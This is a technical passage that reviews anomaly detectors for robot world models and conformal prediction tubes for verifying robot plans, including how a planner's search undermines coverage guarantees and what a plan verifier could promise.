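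An existing detector, PEDM, predicts the next state from the current state and action and measures the error. In 18 tests with noisy observations, its average AUROC was 0.59, barely better than guessing. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps and scores them with isolation forests, which treat a point as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. DEXTER had the best score in 17 of the 18 tests.

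They also combined each detector with a cumulative sum calibrated for 1% false alarms. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, DEXTER raised the alarm after 13 to 23 steps on average, and PEDM after 79 to 199. PEDM did better on sudden, severe faults in the same task, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 for DEXTER. The published procedure resets the sum at zero during use but not during calibration, which would roughly double the false-alarm rate if the scores were independent.

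In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average over the window, and the similarity of the last value to the others. Over twelve tests with noisy observations, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, and training took 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all twelve tests, but their table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82.

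Reordering the first nine values in a window of ten changes neither statistic, so DEEDEE is only weakly sensitive to order. Like DEXTER, it scores each component of the state separately and averages the results. It can therefore miss an unfamiliar combination of familiar values, such as a new arrangement of boxes.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with a fixed policy. They fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary trajectories, then introduced one of nine faults at step 166 of 500, with 20 trajectories per fault. For each of six faults, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and how many steps it took to raise an alarm. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised one.

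| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor values shuffled over time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 |
| Engine stuck | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Movements larger than normal | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Movements gradually growing larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
| Movements larger after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

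A delayed reading is a real state from a few steps earlier, so it looks familiar and only its timing is wrong. This fault was hard to detect even with the best detector. PEDM did best on average, unlike in the 2024 tests, probably because several of these faults change how the lander responds to its engines. Its alarms came late because its threshold was the highest score on held-out data. The cumulative sum had an average AUROC of 0.50, so adding up scores evidently helps only if the scores respond to the fault.

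Mittag and colleagues also found that some scores rise during ordinary episodes. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but only 0.54 when they compared them with ordinary steps at the same point in the episode. A plan check needs the same comparison if its scores drift with time. The study covers one task and one policy, so its ranking of detectors may not hold elsewhere.

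These detectors monitor a robot in operation, where real outcomes are available. PEDM could not score a plan before execution, because the plan's states are the model's own predictions and there are no real outcomes to compare them with. Window statistics and densities can score a plan in advance, but a prediction that looks familiar can still be wrong. To judge a plan before execution, engineers also need to know how large the model's errors become over the whole trajectory.

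### Conformal prediction for trajectories

*Conformal prediction* turns the ranking argument for worst scores into a bound on prediction error. Engineers set aside $n$ trajectories that they did not use for training. As *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) notes, errors on training data follow a different distribution. For each trajectory, the engineers roll the model out with the recorded actions and compute

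$$R=\max_{t\le H}\frac{\|s_t-\hat s_t\|}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\sigma_t$ is a typical error after $t$ steps, fixed beforehand. They sort the scores and let $q$ be number $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. For 99 trajectories and $\alpha=5\%$, this is the 95th. The next trajectory then stays within $q\,\sigma_t$ of its prediction at every step with a probability of at least 95%. These distances form a *tube* around the predicted trajectory.

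The proof requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the recorded trajectories and the new one must be equally likely. Steps within a trajectory may depend on each other. The proof does not require a complete state or an accurate model, though a poor model produces a wide tube.

The 95% is an average over many calibration sets and many new trajectories. For a single calibration set of 99 trajectories, the true rate is typically within about two percentage points of 95%. The rate can be far lower under particular conditions. If 2% of drives cross a wet floor, the tube can fail on all of them without violating the guarantee.

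A support check can also test the whole tube, not just the predicted states. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) require the tube to lie in a region that contains most of the calibration data. This would help with the balancing robot, whose real tilt leaves the data even though its predicted state never does. Nath and colleagues stress that staying in this region is separate from exchangeability, which their guarantee must still assume.

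### Why a search breaks the guarantee

Calibration with recorded actions does not account for the planner's search. If each of 300 candidates has a 5% chance of leaving its tube, about 15 will do so, and the search may favour those. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the same effect in experiments that compare treatments, where the estimated benefit of the treatment that looks best is too high on average. This is known as the winner's curse or optimiser's curse. Selection can also undermine conformal prediction directly. According to *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025), keeping the smallest of several valid prediction sets generally loses the coverage guarantee.

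The surroundings may also react to the plan. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses conformal regions around predicted trajectories to plan safely. If people step aside for the robot, however, a new plan changes how they move, and earlier recordings no longer match their behavior. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because updating the regions with new recordings changes the plan, which changes people's movements again. It therefore alternates between planning and collecting new trajectories.

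Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) combine a tube with a continuation test in *JEPA-Shield* to park simulated cars and tractor-trailers from overhead images. Their planner keeps the opening actions of a candidate plan only if the vehicle could then brake to a stop with its whole tube clear of obstacles. They calibrated the tube on 1,000 held-out trajectories with recorded actions. The table shows success rates in three settings, with 96 attempts in each.

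| Version | Car | Tractor-trailer | Car, photorealistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube and continuation test | 84% | 82% | 99% |
| Continuation test without tube | 78% | 73% | 98% |
| Neither | 75% | 60% | 84% |

The full version had no collisions or other violations in 288 attempts, while 34% of the tractor-trailer attempts with neither safeguard were unsafe. If the true violation rate were 1%, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no violations in 288 attempts. Kim and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold jointly for all the candidates the planner examines. Applying it to the chosen plan requires the extra assumption that this plan is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories. The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle executes the plan without replanning, but in the tests it replanned every 0.2 seconds.

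Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, change the score so that it survives a search. They score a planning problem, not a single trajectory:

$$R=\max_{\text{feasible plans}}\;\max_t\;\|s_t-\hat s_t\|$$

A plan is feasible if the model predicts that it reaches the goal without a collision. The method computes a distance $q$ from the scores of many problems, as before. The planner then treats every obstacle as larger by $q$ and the goal as smaller by $q$. Any plan it finds under these stricter conditions is also feasible under the original ones, so the score already covers it, however the planner found it.

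Computing this score exactly would require executing every feasible plan, so Natraj and colleagues executed ten for each of 100 problems. With a learned model of a simulated quadrotor and a target of 90%, all of the planner's plans succeeded, compared with about 55% without the margin. But ten plans per problem is a small sample, and the planner looked for any feasible route rather than the one with the lowest predicted cost. A search that ranks thousands of candidates might find plans with larger errors than those ten had.

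Engineers can also include the planner in the calibration. They run the full search on fresh problems, then execute and score each final plan. The plan for the next problem is then exchangeable with these, as long as the problems come from the same source and the planner stays the same. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is relative to the data one controller produces, and changing the controller can change those data. Adding a safety margin after calibration changes the controller, so the simplest solution is to fix the margin first and then test the complete planner. If none of 59 executed plans leaves the tube, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

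### What a verifier could guarantee

A verifier that approves or rejects plans could offer a guarantee of this form:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{t\le H}\|s_t-\hat s_t\|\le r\;\text{ for every accepted plan}\Big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

In words, for a planning problem drawn from a stated source, such as delivery requests in one building, there is a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ that the real trajectories of all the plans the verifier accepts stay within a distance $r$ of their predictions. The exact score of Natraj and colleagues supports this form if the verifier accepts only feasible plans. Calibration on final plans supports a weaker version, which covers only the plan the planner submits.

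The weaker version has to account for acceptance. Suppose 5% of submitted plans leave their tubes and the verifier accepts one plan in five. If it accepts all the bad plans, they make up 25% of the accepted plans. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the acceptance rule in advance and calibrating only on plans that pass it.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies a rule of this kind to a robot that handles a bottle. The robot executes a proposed sequence of actions only if the predicted risk of a spill stays below a threshold, and otherwise switches to a fallback controller. The limit on wrongly accepted sequences again depends on the trajectories being exchangeable.

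Several parts of such a guarantee can be proved. If the real robot stays within $r$ of the prediction, and the predicted robot stays more than $r$ from every obstacle, the real robot will not collide at any planned step. Movement between steps needs an extra margin, since a robot driving at one metre per second covers half a metre in each half-second step. If every state in the final part of the tube allows a safe stop, the plan cannot end in a trap. Given exchangeability, the ranking argument gives the probability.

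Both the size of $r$ and the evidence that future problems will resemble the calibration problems come from data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave as reasons why they may not. After deployment, engineers can test the assumption by counting how many accepted plans leave their tubes. If $\alpha$ is 5% and 12 of the next 100 do, the assumption has probably failed, because a true rate of 5% would produce 12 or more only about 0.4% of the time. Monitoring can't reveal a hazard that has not yet occurred, such as the first loaded robot on the ramp. The verifier can catch that hazard only if someone has recorded the load.
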